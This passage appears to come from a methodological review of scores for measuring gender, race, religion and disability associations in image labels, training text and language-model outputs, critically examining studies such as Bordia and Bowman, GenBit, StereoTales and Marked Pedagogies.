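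Aka and colleagues used Open Images, a public collection of millions of photographs with nearly 20,000 possible labels, such as "cat", "leather" and "smiling". They repeatedly ranked the labels by how differently each was associated with "man" and "woman", changing only the score used to measure the gap. They counted photographs, so P(w|g) here is, for example, the share of photographs labelled "woman" that are also labelled "lipstick". The table covers four of the scores and describes the 100 labels with the largest gaps under each.

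| Score | Rarest label in the top 100 (photographs) | Commonest label | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in P(w given g) | 6,104 | 785,045 | 154,961 |
| PMI | 15 | 10,551 | 1,021 |
| PMI normalised by P(w) | 35 | 562,445 | 23,156 |
| PMI normalised by P(w, g) | 34 | 270,748 | 13,869 |

The first two lists could hardly overlap. Only labels with between 6,104 and 10,551 photographs could appear in both.

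The choice of metric also changes which labels appear most associated with women. The labels most skewed towards "woman" by difference included "beauty", "happiness", "smile", "fashion" and "skin", which might lead a reader to worry that the labelling software links women with happiness and beauty. By PMI they were mostly cosmetics and hairstyles, and included "treggings" (126 photographs), "lace wig" (70), "mascara" (539) and "Dido flip", a hairstyle (140). Normalising by P(w, g) produced a mixture of rare and common labels, with "Dido flip" near "long hair" (56,832) and "lipstick" (8,688). The four highest labels by difference were "female", "woman", "girl" and "lady", which should be left out of such a ranking for the same reason as label words in text.

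Of the ten scores, PMI, squared PMI and what Aka and colleagues call the log-likelihood ratio had the same top 100 labels. (Their log-likelihood ratio is not the significance test that linguists know by a similar name.) With two groups, the gap under each of these three scores can be obtained from the gap under one of the others by doubling it, adding the same constant for every label, or both, which does not change the order of the labels. The plain difference and two measures of overlap, the Jaccard index and the Sørensen–Dice coefficient, shared about 70 of their top 100 labels. Squared PMI and Sørensen–Dice shared only seven.

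Aka and colleagues recommend normalised PMI because it finds both rare and common labels. The PMI gap depends only on the ratio between the two groups' rates, not on how common a label is, yet its top 100 labels were all fairly rare. Aka and colleagues attribute this to noise, since a rare label can reach a very large ratio if it appears with "man" in a single photograph. Normalising gives common labels a better chance of ranking highly. They add that common labels with modest ratios still matter to the people who use the software, and that sorting labels into frequency bands would require a separate threshold for each band.

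That is a reasonable case against unnormalised PMI, but a weaker one for the normalised version. A list with both rare and common labels does not necessarily contain the most biased ones, and the study had no independent record to check against. Normalising also did not remove the noise, since both normalised top 100s still included a label that appeared with one of the genders in only one photograph. Smoothing or an interval around each score would address that more directly.

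The study also relies on labels that software predicted, including "man" and "woman", and people verified some of them. If the software uses long hair to predict "woman", the labels "long hair" and "woman" will occur together more often than they should. Predicted labels suit the aim of Aka and colleagues, who wanted to find what a model has learned, but their rankings cannot show how men and women appear in the photographs. Aka and colleagues also treat each photograph's labels as an unordered set, or "bag of words", so a picture of a man and a woman with one bicycle adds to the count of "bike" for both, whoever is riding it.

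### An early score for text

Bordia and Bowman published one of the best-known scores for text in 2019. It is the logarithm of a two-group ratio:

bias(w) = log[ P(w|female) / P(w|male) ]

A positive score means that a word is associated more with female label words than with male ones. They calculated scores for Penn Treebank (mostly news), WikiText-2 (from Wikipedia) and a sample of CNN and Daily Mail articles. They then trained a small recurrent neural network, an older kind of language model, on each collection and had it generate about a million words. They summarised each text by averaging the absolute scores of its words. The table gives these averages for the ten-word window and for the version in which a neighbour's weight shrinks with distance.

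| | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text, ten-word window | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Generated text, ten-word window | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Training text, distance weighting | 3.81 | 3.70 | 0.77 |
| Generated text, distance weighting | 2.23 | 3.48 | 0.43 |

If the logarithms are natural, an average of 0.83 means a typical word was about 2.3 times as likely near one gender's label words as near the other's. An average of 3.81 would mean 45 times as likely, which is hard to believe for ordinary news text. Bordia and Bowman do not explain the jump. Whatever caused it, the distance-weighted figures for the first two collections are poor evidence of how journalists or Wikipedia editors write.

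Their printed formula for P(w|g) also divides by the label words' share of the collection. In the log-ratio, this adds the same constant to every word's score:

printed score = log of the plain ratio + log(number of male label words / number of female label words)

If male label words are twice as common as female ones, every score moves 0.69 towards female. The ranking stays the same, but a score of zero no longer means equal rates, and the average absolute score can change a lot. For example, three words with plain scores of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 have an average absolute score of 0.33 before the shift and 0.69 after it.

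The printed formula also conflicts with Bordia and Bowman's statement that "doctor" and "nurse" would both score zero with an infinite window. It would instead give both words a score of log(male label words / female label words). One of the sums probably contains a mistake. If the first sum ran over all the words in the collection, the formula would reduce to the number of times w occurs near g divided by the number of times g occurs, and both words would score zero as intended. It is unclear from the paper alone which version produced the published averages.

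### Did the models amplify the bias?

Bordia and Bowman preferred to compare training and generated text word by word. They fitted a straight line that predicts each word's score in the generated text from its score in the training text:

score in generated text = β × score in training text + constant

A slope β above 1 would mean that the model exaggerated the differences between words. With the ten-word window, the slopes were 0.40 for Penn Treebank, 0.29 for WikiText-2 and 0.22 for CNN/Daily Mail. The constant in the printed formula affects the average but not the slope, because shifting every score changes only the line's intercept. But sampling error in the training scores pulls the slope towards zero, so a slope of 0.22 does not prove that the model weakened the association.

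A reader who saw only the paper's example words would conclude that the model amplified bias in general. "Crying" went from 0.28 in the CNN/Daily Mail training text to 0.70 in the generated text, "fragile" from 0.44 to 0.94, and "leadership" from −0.25 to −0.74. Every word in the two published lists for that collection is further from zero in the generated text than in the training text, although the average word is closer to zero, so the lists are clearly not a random sample.

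The effect of their debiasing method also depends on the measure. The method penalizes the model during training for storing gender information in the vectors of neutral words. On CNN/Daily Mail, a penalty weight of 0.5 lowered the average score with the ten-word window from 0.51 to 0.34, and the model predicted text about as well as before. With distance weighting, the average for the same model rose from 0.43 to 0.79. The slope fell from 0.22 to 0.14 with the ten-word window and from 0.29 to 0.20 with distance weighting, which supports their preference for the slope. With a stronger penalty weight of 1, the ten-word average rose to 0.62, above its value with no penalty.

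The word lists in the appendix put "wife" among the male words and "husband" among the female ones, though for WikiText-2 they list the capitalised "Wife" as female. This could be a mistake, or it could be because "wife" often occurs in text about men. If the counts used these lists, "his wife" would have counted as two male words.

*Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function* (Qian, Muaz and colleagues, 2019) compares the penalty with a new method that trains the model to give equal probability to the two words in pairs such as "he" and "she". It also tests training on a dataset doubled by adding a copy of every sentence with the gendered words swapped. The experiments use Daily Mail articles and two versions of the score. The raw version compares how often a word occurs near male and near female words. The conditional version first divides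 each count by the number of words for that gender.

| Text | Raw score | Conditional score | Male words per female word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training articles | 0.340 | 0.213 | not given |
| Ordinary model | 0.531 | 0.282 | 1.415 |
| Model with Bordia and Bowman's penalty | 0.381 | 0.329 | 1.028 |
| Model trained on swapped copies | 0.208 | 0.149 | 1.037 |
| Model with the equalising method | 0.218 | 0.153 | 1.049 |

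The penalty appears to reduce bias by the raw score but increase it by the conditional score. The last column suggests this is because the model with the penalty wrote about men and women almost equally often, which lowers the raw score for most words even if associations stay the same. That is an improvement in representation but not in association. The formulas imply that the two scores for this model should differ by at most the logarithm of 1.028, about 0.03, but they differ by 0.05. Qian and colleagues may have counted gendered words differently in different columns.

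Qian and colleagues' results on amplification also conflict with the earlier ones. The ordinary model's text scored higher than the training articles on both versions, while Bordia and Bowman found lower scores in generated text from a similar source. The two studies used different models, amounts of text and cut-offs. Qian and colleagues kept only words that occurred more than 20 times near gendered words, but this cut-off is still low. A word with 21 such occurrences and no true leaning would have an average absolute score of roughly 0.35 by chance, which is higher than any conditional score in the table.

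### GenBit, a tool for scoring datasets

Microsoft later built the log-ratio into a tool that *Responsible-AI-Toolbox-GenBit* describes as a way for developers to measure gender bias in their datasets. *GenBiT* (Sengupta, Maher and colleagues, 2021) gives the same formula for P(w|g), including the extra division. The tool multiplies each co-occurrence by 0.95 for every word of distance, smooths the counts and averages the absolute scores into one number for the dataset.

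The meaning of that number depends on the language. Sengupta and colleagues treat scores above 0.30 as moderate to high bias in English, but the threshold is 0.60 in German, 1.00 in Italian and 1.10 in Russian. Grammar explains part of the difference. In French, "polite" has one form for a waiter and another for a waitress, so each form looks strongly gendered even if writers call both equally polite. The thresholds differ even though the tool reduces such variants to a shared base form and drops ambiguous pronouns.

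The score also varies with the amount of text. Sengupta and colleagues report scores for samples of 6,000, 12,000 and 24,000 items of news commentary, but the row labels appear to be in the wrong order. The sentence counts in the row marked 24,000 add up to 6,000, those in the row marked 6,000 to about 12,000, and those in the row marked 12,000 to about 24,000. With the labels corrected, the English scores are 1.58 for the smallest sample, 1.27 for the middle one and 1.33 for the largest. The smallest sample also scores highest in French and Italian, as expected from sampling error. Sengupta and colleagues interpreted the rise between two of these rows as a sign that the score is sensitive to bias, and concluded that a change of 0.1 could be significant. But the share of male words was almost the same in those samples, so a change of 0.1 could equally come from the size of the sample.

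An average of absolute scores does not reach zero even for balanced text. The team built a set of 300 sentences with nearly equal numbers of male and female words, and it scored 0.16, over half the English threshold. Balancing the number of gendered words may also do little to reduce association. In one English sample, adding machine-written sentences cut the male share of gendered words from 82% to 58% but lowered the score only from 1.27 to 1.26.

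Later studies changed the formula again. *Unraveling Downstream Gender Bias from Large Language Models* (Wambsganss, Su and colleagues, 2023) applied the GenBit score to German reviews of a business plan by 231 students, some of whom had writing suggestions from a language model. It found no significant difference between the groups. Its P(w|g) omits the extra division, and it puts the male rate on top, so a positive score indicates a male association instead of a female one. *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) puts the female rate on top again and applies the score to German model output, keeping any word that occurs at least twice. Anyone comparing such studies has to check the sign, the denominator and the cut-off first.

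### Audits of training text

Language models learn from far larger collections than Penn Treebank, and some of their creators publish word counts for these collections. In an early example, *The Pile* takes the difference between how often each adjective or adverb occurs in a sentence with "he" and with "she", and weights it by the square root of the word's frequency. If the weighting multiplies the difference, it favours common words even more than the plain difference does; if it divides, the result is closer to a z-score. "Military", "criminal" and "offensive" leaned most towards men, and "little", "married", "sexual" and "happy" towards women. For race, the words most associated with "black" were "unarmed", "civil", "criminal" and "scary".

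Other audits measure only representation, by counting how often a collection mentions each group. *ROBBIE* (Esiobu, Tan and colleagues, 2023) did this for several training collections.

A dataset's purpose can determine the result of a bias measurement. Zhang and colleagues examined 9,496 pairs of group and trait words in RedditBias, a dataset for testing models for bias. The mutual information, which is the average PMI of the pairs weighted by how often each occurs, was 1.02 bits, nearly ten times the figure for Wikipedia. But RedditBias was designed to collect hateful language, so strong associations were to be expected, and the figure does not show how Reddit users normally write.

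The audits from 2026 look at more specialised text. Soetan counted twelve words in hospital notes of the kind used to train ClinicalBERT, a medical language model. The published rates suggest roughly how much text was counted for each group. Every rate for Asian patients is a whole multiple of 4.76 per 10,000 words, which is equivalent to one occurrence in 2,100 words. The same reasoning suggests about 2,400 words for Hispanic patients, 13,000 for Black patients and 89,000 for white patients. This is a tiny sample of the database, which covers more than 40,000 patients. The table shows the rates per 10,000 words for four of the twelve words, with the implied number of occurrences in brackets.

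| Word | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Max-minus-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "refused" | 7.75 (69) | 15.38 (20) | 12.50 (3) | 0.00 (0) | 15.38 |
| "presented" | 41.91 (373) | 50.77 (66) | 37.50 (9) | 38.10 (8) | 13.27 |
| "cooperative" | 4.61 (41) | 3.08 (4) | 12.50 (3) | 4.76 (1) | 9.42 |
| "agitated" | 4.38 (39) | 4.62 (6) | 4.17 (1) | 0.00 (0) | 4.62 |

"Refused" has the highest max-minus-min score of all twelve words, but the zero count for Asian patients is weak evidence of a difference. If the word were used at the same rate as for white patients, a sample of 2,100 words would still contain no "refused" about 20% of the time. The difference between Black and white patients is better supported, with a z-score of about 2.7 if occurrences are independent. They may not be, since one patient who repeatedly refused treatment could account for several of the 20 occurrences. The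 high rate of "cooperative" for Hispanic patients is based on three occurrences.

Soetan then checked whether the model's word predictions shifted in the same direction as these counts when a sentence named a patient's race and gender. In 21 of 32 significant results they shifted the opposite way, and Soetan concludes that the model creates most of its bias instead of inheriting it from the notes. The counts are too small to support this conclusion. For "agitated", the rates for Black and white patients are almost equal, so the direction of the difference is close to arbitrary. If each direction were decided by a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 11 would occur about 11% of the time. For "compliance", the paper's main table gives a higher rate for Black patients than for white patients (7.69 and 5.17), but its appendix gives a lower one (6.43 and 8.21).

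The newest audit, *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026), covered far more text, about 2.1 million pairs of instructions and responses used to fine-tune OLMo 3, an open language model. Female nouns and pronouns were 7.7% more common than male ones. But when a classifier labelled the gender of each mention of 15 occupations, it labelled the mentions of most occupations mainly male.

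Those occupation figures are shares of the form P(g|w), which are usually higher for whichever group the text mentions more. Here that group is women, so the male lean in occupations cannot be a side effect of more text about men. The classifier may be a weak point, because it is a language model and might guess "male" for an engineer whose gender is not stated. Gadhia and colleagues judged the 7.7% surplus too small to explain how often the fine-tuned model made its characters women. They also describe work by Thaler and colleagues (2026), who found gender associations with occupations in Dolma, the training collection for an earlier OLMo model, and even stronger ones in that model's output.

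### Topic, genre and real differences

A gap in word rates can arise even if writers describe two groups in exactly the same way. Suppose a newspaper uses "injury" 4 times per thousand words in its sports pages and 0.5 times in its lifestyle pages, whether it is writing about men or women. If 80% of its text about men and 30% of its text about women is in the sports pages, and the rest is in the lifestyle pages, the overall rates are 3.3 and 1.55 per thousand. The max-minus-min score is 1.75 per thousand, although it would be zero within either section. Bordia and Bowman explain their results in a similar way. They note that Penn Treebank and WikiText-2 cover business, science, politics and sport, which they call male-dominated fields, while CNN/Daily Mail has a wider range of topics and lower scores.

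Genre can have an even larger effect. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a huge collection of web pages and lists the words most associated with six religious labels. It uses TF-IDF, a weight that rises with a word's frequency in a text and falls if many other texts contain the word. "Dating" had a weight of 0.212 for "jewish", 0.192 for "christian", 0.164 for "muslim", 0.146 for "hindu", 0.133 for "buddhist" and 0.009 for "atheist". Its max-minus-min score is therefore 0.203, the highest of any word in the published religion tables. "Singles" and "personals" show the same pattern. Dating sites evidently advertise to people of particular religions and rarely to atheists, so these scores reflect web advertising and almost nothing about how people describe Jews or Christians.

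"God" and "church" both had higher weights for "atheist" than for "christian", presumably because people often use the word "atheist" in arguments about religion. Similarly, *The Pile* reports that "religious" often occurs with "atheist", but warns that this probably reflects the conversations in which the word comes up, not a description of atheists. It also suggests that news reports about suspects may explain why the words around phrases such as "asian man" were negative on average. For age, the words most associated with "old" in *The FineWeb Datasets* include "just", "new" and "like", probably because "old" so often describes things instead of people.

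Counting within one topic or genre at a time can remove some of these effects. A researcher could compare text about men and women only in sports reports, or leave out pages from dating sites. But this can also remove part of what the study was meant to find. If a newspaper covers men mainly as athletes and women mainly as celebrities, many readers would call that choice biased, and a language model trained on its articles could learn it. Reporting both an overall score and a score for each section is more informative than reporting either alone, because only the overall score reflects the choice of topics.

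Real differences between groups are harder to separate from differences in how the text describes them, because the text does not record the two independently. A higher rate of "refused" in notes on Black patients could mean that staff describe the same behaviour differently, that those patients decline treatment more often, or that staff offer them different treatment. Similarly, "nurse" would occur near "she" more often than near "he" even in an accurate account, because most nurses are women. To tell accuracy from exaggeration, researchers need employment figures or some other record from outside the text.

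## Experiments that prompt language models with different groups

A newspaper may use "injury" more often for men simply because it writes more about men's sport. Researchers can rule out this explanation by having a language model write the text. They fix a prompt, such as a request for a story about someone at a job interview, and change only the group it names. They collect many texts for each version and compare how often words, phrases or traits occur. Every group appears in the same settings equally often, so the choice of texts can't create a difference in topic. If the model still writes about sport more often in the stories about men, that is a response to the word "man" and counts as a finding.

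The comparison depends on well-chosen labels, though. Pan and colleagues used five names for each gender, including "Aisha" and "Kai" as well as "Emily" and "John", so they varied ethnicity along with gender. For race they used phrases such as "Lamar, black race", which few people would write. A label can also change a story for a good reason. *Contrastive Analysis of Linguistic Representations in Large Language Model Outputs* compares stories about a work meeting in which Ana either is blind or wears glasses. The stories in which she is blind might reasonably mention accessible documents more often.

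The instructions around the label also affect the results. When Pan and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, for stories about two characters, they found 277 concepts linked to women and 167 linked to men. When they asked for negative experiences, the counts rose to 524 and 329. Each result therefore describes a model's response to one kind of request, often an artificial one, since few people ask a chatbot for thousands of ten-sentence stories about strangers.

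### Traits in 650,000 stories

Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, collected about 650,000 stories from 23 language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They requested stories of about 200 words, using prompts that each combined one of 36 situations, such as playing chess or going to jail, with one fact about the main character. The 79 possible facts covered 19 attributes, such as "Muslim" for religion and "retired" for employment. This gave 2,844 stories per model in each of ten languages. Native speakers translated the prompts by hand.

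The prompt fixed one attribute and left the model to supply the others. If it made the character Jewish, for example, the researchers looked at which job, income and age the model added. Three language models read each story and chose a value for every attribute from the same fixed list, or "unknown" if the story gave no clear evidence, and the researchers used the majority answer. Two of the three were also among the 23 models that wrote the stories.

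This method counts traits instead of words. "She drew her pension" and "he had left the factory for good" can both count as "retired", so a trait doesn't look rare just because writers express it in many ways. Unlike a word list, the same list of traits works in Arabic, Hindi and Dutch. As with document shares, each story counts only once per trait.

The fixed list of 19 attributes cannot reveal anything outside it, such as a pitying tone in stories about one group. The readers also make mistakes. In a check of 30 English and French stories, their answers differed from a human's on 4.8% of attributes, and they answered "unknown" for another 8.7% where the human saw an answer. For professional field, which appears in many of the harmful associations, they chose a different value in 13.3% of cases. Le Jeune and colleagues did not run this check on the other eight languages.

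The prompt also encourages the model to supply traits, because it asks for many details about the character's background and suggests some, such as sexual orientation, religion and immigration status. An ordinary story would leave most of these out. Including them makes the traits easier to count, but the totals do not measure how often stereotypes appear in the stories people normally request.

Le Jeune and colleagues then tested each model's stories for associations. For every pair of attributes, such as religion and professional field, they applied four filters:

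1. Fisher's exact test, which estimates how likely such an uneven table would be if the two attributes were unrelated, with a correction for the number of tests.
2. A minimum for Cramér's V, a measure of how strongly two attributes are related overall. The minimum is 0.3 if either attribute has only two values, and lower otherwise.
3. A second Fisher test for each pair of values, such as "Jewish" and "business, finance and legal", with a stricter correction.
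4. A lift of at least 2.

Lift is the probability of a trait given a group, divided by its overall probability:

lift = P(trait | group) / P(trait)

If 12% of Jewish characters and 5% of all characters worked in finance, the lift would be 2.4. The natural logarithm of lift is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) described earlier, so a lift cut-off of 2 is the same as a PMI cut-off of about 0.69.

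They ran the tests once with all ten languages pooled, which gave 784 associations, and once for each language, which gave 1,469. Many appeared in both, leaving 1,580 distinct associations.

### Which associations people judged harmful

Most of these associations are unsurprising, such as children being students. To identify the harmful ones, Le Jeune and colleagues recruited 247 people in the UK. Each person judged 50 associations, and each association received about eight ratings. Participants saw the associations but not the stories. They rated how far they agreed that each one reinforced a harmful stereotype, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and said whether they thought it was common in reality. An association counted as harmful if its median rating was at least 4.

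By this rule, 15% of the associations were harmful. Each model produced about 200 harmless associations and between 20 (MiniMax M2.5) and 45 (Gemini 3 Flash) harmful ones. The table gives examples, the last two of which did not count as harmful.

| Fact in the prompt | Trait the model added | Mean rating | Common in reality, according to raters | Models (of 23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works in agriculture | illiterate | 4.62 | yes | 5 |
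| Christian | basic education | 4.17 | yes | 12 |
| Non-binary | works in the arts | 3.88 | yes | 23 |
| Woman | administrative or support job | 3.88 | yes | 3 |
| Low income | basic education | 3.86 | yes | 23 |
| Works in business, finance or law | Jewish | 3.71 | no | 12 |
| Child | homeless | 1.57 | no | 5 |
| Child | student | 1.12 | yes | 23 |

The ratings for individual associations are rough. City dwellers without children received 4.29, well above the 3.71 for Jewish people in finance, a centuries-old antisemitic stereotype. Each association had only seven or eight raters, so a few unusual answers can produce an order like this. The totals for each model are less sensitive to unusual answers, but they still depend on the panel, which was 90% White and lived entirely in the UK. Such a panel might not recognise a stereotype that is hurtful in India or Ukraine, so Le Jeune and colleagues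 treat their counts of harmful associations as minimums.

The 23 models also rated the associations, and their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The models gave lower harm ratings than people did to associations involving religion, immigration, income or age, and higher ones to those involving gender. A developer who used a model to screen its own stories might therefore miss much of what people object to.

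Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and models that users rated more highly in chatbot comparisons had slightly more harmful associations. Many associations appeared in models from different companies. The share of harmful associations found in at least half the models is 25% in the main text but 20% in an appendix. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that shared training data is a likely cause of the overlap, but they did not test this.

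The language of the prompt made a large difference. About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in at most two of the ten languages. Stories in English, for instance, linked Latin American immigrants to low education. Some of this variation may come from small samples, because each model wrote only 36 stories per attribute value in each language. An association of moderate strength could pass the tests in two languages and narrowly fail in the other eight.

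Some associations may also reflect an attribute other than the one in the prompt. Le Jeune and colleagues argue that in English, the label "Christian" leads models to write about working-class immigrants from Latin America, which could explain why Christian characters had less education. The analysis covers only two attributes at a time, so it cannot separate religion from origin.

Le Jeune and colleagues also found that instructions forbidding stereotypical depictions reduced the number of harmful associations, but instructions encouraging diverse and inclusive characters had little effect.

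### Words in feedback on identical essays

Feedback on student writing offers a more realistic test, because teachers already use language models for it. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) gave four models the same 600 essays by middle school students and asked for comments that would help the student revise. Some prompts included no information about the student, while others added one sentence, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student is White". Because the essays were the same across prompts, differences in the comments between prompts could not come from the quality of the writing.

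They counted words and compared each pair of conditions using the log-odds method with an informative prior built from the two sets of feedback combined. They removed stop words and words about the essay topics. They kept only words that occurred at least 30 times, had a z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96, and were significant for more than one model.

If the models' random errors were independent, that last rule would cut the share of words that pass by chance from about 5% in any one model to about 0.7% that pass in the same direction in at least two of the four. Repeating a test on several models is therefore a useful substitute for a formal correction, provided that the models do not share quirks.

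For each label, Tan and colleagues listed the 20 words with the highest z-scores. The words for Black students, compared with White students, included "great", "powerful", "experience" and "systemic". Comments to White students used "evidence", "unclear" and "grammar" more often. Comments to girls used "love" and "empathy" more often than comments to boys. English learners saw more about spelling and verbs and less about evidence and argument than students with no label.

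A teacher may want some of these changes. For example, a student with a learning disability might benefit from shorter sentences and simpler words. But it is much harder to justify giving a Black student more praise and less criticism for the same essay.

To measure the size of the changes, Tan and colleagues calculated each label's 20 words as a share of the feedback, again leaving out stop words and essay topics. They published the share without a label and the estimated change for each label, which is enough to calculate a max-minus-min score. The table shows this calculation for all eight labels, with shares in percent.

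| Label | No label | With the label | With the contrasting label | Highest minus lowest | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low achievement | 10.61 | 12.98 | 6.36 (high achievement) | 6.62 | 2.04 |
| Unmotivated | 5.80 | 10.06 | 6.76 (motivated) | 4.26 | 1.73 |
| English learner | 4.91 | 8.74 | none | 3.83 | 1.78 |
| Learning disability | 3.26 | 6.60 | none | 3.33 | 2.02 |
| Hispanic | 1.71 | 3.72 | 2.02 (White) | 2.01 | 2.18 |
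| Black | 1.04 | 2.91 | 1.39 (White) | 1.87 | 2.81 |
| Asian | 2.45 | 3.88 | 2.77 (White) | 1.44 | 1.59 |
| Female | 6.08 | 6.65 | 5.73 (male) | 0.93 | 1.16 |

Low achievement ranks first by difference and "Black" ranks sixth, but "Black" ranks first by ratio. As before, the difference favours common words, here "should", "explain" and "correct", and the ratio favours rare ones. The words on the list for Black students are nearly three times as common with the label, but that is fewer than two extra words in every hundred counted. A school would look at the difference to see how much its feedback changes overall, and at the ratio to find language that appears mainly when a prompt mentions race.

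The size of the gap in the "Black" row also depends on the comparison. It is 1.87 points when compared with no label, but 1.52 when compared with "White", because telling the models that a student was White raised the share of these words from 1.04% to 1.39%. Presumably, any mention of race brings up words such as "diverse" and "perspective".

The figures are probably slightly too high, because Tan and colleagues chose the 20 words and measured their share in the same feedback. They could have avoided this by choosing the words from the feedback on half the essays and measuring their share in the feedback on the rest.

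For demographic labels such as "Black" or "female", only 24–38% of the top words were the same for both essay topics, compared with 63–72% for achievement, motivation and learning needs. Tan and colleagues note that many of the words that differed were near-synonyms. When they replaced the demographic labels with names such as "Lakisha" and "Juan", the effects were smaller and less consistent. A test that states a student's race may therefore overstate the effects in a classroom tool that knows only the student's name.

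### Phrases, concepts and keywords in stories

Counting single words can miss a pattern that is obvious in phrases. *Contrastive Analysis of Linguistic Representations in Large Language Model Outputs* compares phrases in Spanish stories that Llama 3.3 70B wrote about characters with and without a disability. It treats phrases as the same expression if they have the same content words in dictionary form, in any order, so the Spanish for "faced several obstacles" and "obstacles he had faced" count together. Rare wordings of the same expression can then have a combined count high enough to compare.

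The score is a difference in PMI, which makes it a log-ratio. The analysis includes single words that occur at least 40 times, and expressions with two, three or four content words that occur at least 20, 15 or 10 times, respectively. Their scores must be at least 0.5 in either direction. The analysis leaves out expressions that refer to the disability itself, such as "dyslexic".

"Anyone can overcome" scored 3.38, so it was about 29 times as common in the stories about disabled characters if the logarithms are natural. "Became an inspiration" scored 1.57, or nearly five times as common. Expressions about sharing laughter scored −0.97, so they were 2.6 times as common in the other stories. Disability researchers use the term "inspiration porn" for stories that present disabled people mainly as a source of uplift for others. None of these expressions is insulting, so a search for offensive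 words would have missed them.

The cut-offs are less convincing than the examples. The minimum score of 0.5 is about one standard deviation of the scores from random splits of the stories. If those scores followed a normal distribution, about a third would pass by chance. Four expressions, including "inclusive and accessible", tie for the highest score of 4.42. The method replaces infinite scores with the largest finite one, so most of the four probably never occurred in the comparison stories. The tie hides any difference in how often they occurred in the other stories.

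A program then adds up the scores of the expressions in each three-sentence passage and ranks the passages, so that experts can read the most unusual ones and judge them in context. Counts alone cannot distinguish "overcome" in a patronising moral from "overcome" in an ordinary sentence about a broken lift.

Pan and colleagues applied their distinctiveness score to concepts such as "determined" or "practices meditation" in stories set in 87 places. The score subtracts the lowest count among the other groups. They kept a concept for a group if its score was above zero and a chi-squared test, which checks for a difference in the concept's frequency anywhere among the groups, gave a p-value below 0.05.

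These two rules can link one concept to almost every group. Suppose "nervous" describes 30, 5, 5 and 4 characters in four groups of equal size. The chi-squared test is highly significant because of the first group, and every group except the last has a score above zero. The method would therefore record three associations, even though two of them come from a difference of only one character. In healthcare settings, "nervous" is among the top ten race associations for both White and Asian characters, like "nostalgic" in the earlier example.

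The p-values suggest that some of the gender results are noise, and Pan and colleagues report no correction for multiple tests. If a study tested many concepts with no real differences and kept those with p-values below 0.05, the p-values it kept would average about 0.025. In the stories with a single character, the average was 0.024 for the 113 concepts linked to men and 0.020 for the 169 linked to women. For the four religions it was about 0.010, so those associations look more reliable, though many are unsurprising, such as Buddhists meditating. This check is rough because small counts allow few possible p-values.

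The scores also seem too small. With two genders, a difference of fewer than four characters cannot be significant. The largest settings have 1,200 stories per gender, so no significant score should be below 4/1,200, or 0.0033. Yet the average for men in the single-character stories is 0.0018. The program may have divided by the number of concepts instead of the number of characters. Without checking the code, readers can't be sure that these scores are shares of characters.

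In *BIASEDTALES-ML*, Ouyang, Luo and colleagues (2026) generated 349,920 bedtime stories in eight languages with three small open models. In each prompt, a parent gives their nationality, religion and social class and asks for a story for a six-year-old boy, girl or child. The prompts cover every combination of 27 nationalities, six religions, two classes, three words for the parent and three for the child. Each model generated five stories per combination in each language. The prompts for boys and girls therefore have the same mix of parent backgrounds.

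The labels describe the family that asks for the story, not the characters in it. A difference between stories for boys and girls could arise because the model makes the hero the same gender as the child, because it associates girls and boys with different tastes in stories, or for both reasons.

Another language model extracted adjectives, settings and cultural references from each story. Two people checked 800 of the stories and judged 85.6% of the extracted items to be at least partly supported by the text. Ouyang and colleagues then ranked the items by log-odds z-score. With the Qwen model, stories for boys more often included "forest" and "river", and stories for girls more often included "kitchen" and "garden". Stories for working-class families more often included "market" and "diligent", while those for wealthy families more often included "creative" and, again, "garden".

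They also grouped adjectives into categories, such as intellect and warmth towards others, and computed the logarithm of the ratio between each category's frequency for boys and for girls. They limited this score to between −2 and 2, so all categories at least 7.4 times as common for a given gender get the same score. In the two larger models, words about warmth and relationships were more common in stories for girls in every language.

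The smallest model had scores close to zero. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to its limited vocabulary, since it used generic phrases such as "family values" for every group. A low score can thus mean that a model writes dull stories, so a fair comparison between models should account for the variety of their vocabulary.

Only 49.3% of the stories requested in Swahili passed an automatic check that they were in that language, and for one of the larger models only 31.3% did. The researchers excluded the rest, which left much less text for Swahili. They also report a larger overall difference between boys' and girls' stories in Swahili for the smallest model. Part of that difference could be sampling error, because measures of distance between word distributions tend to be too high in small samples.

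### What a max-minus-min score would have found

The five experiments differ in almost every choice that affects a score.

| Study | What the prompt changes | What is counted | Score | Main cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le Jeune and colleagues | one fact about the character | traits from a fixed list | lift | corrected significance tests, lift of at least 2 |
| Tan and colleagues | one label for the student | words | log-odds z-score | z beyond ±1.96, 30 occurrences, more than one model |
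| *Contrastive Analysis of Linguistic Representations in Large Language Model Outputs* | disability or none | grouped expressions | log of the ratio | 10 to 40 occurrences, score beyond ±0.5 |
| Pan and colleagues | character's name, race or religion | concepts in characters' descriptions | count minus the lowest other group's count, divided by the group's total | score above zero, p below 0.05 |
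| Ouyang and colleagues | the family's background and the child's gender | extracted keywords | log-odds z-score | no fixed minimum reported for keywords |

A max-minus-min score would have found some large gaps that a lift threshold of 2 excludes. Suppose 70% of all characters have children, but the share is 100% in one group and 50% in another. The max-minus-min score is 50 percentage points, but the lift is at most 1.43 for having children and 1.67 for being childless, so neither passes the threshold. But if 4% of farm workers were illiterate and nobody in ten other occupations of equal size was, the lift would be 11 and the max-minus-min score only 4 points. Ranking by max-minus-min could easily have put the association that raters found most harmful near the bottom of the list.

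The Spanish expressions would have had the same problem. "Anyone can overcome" has at most four content words in the analysis and can make up only a small share of any story, so common words would have outranked it. Filtering by ratio first and then sorting by difference would have kept it visible.

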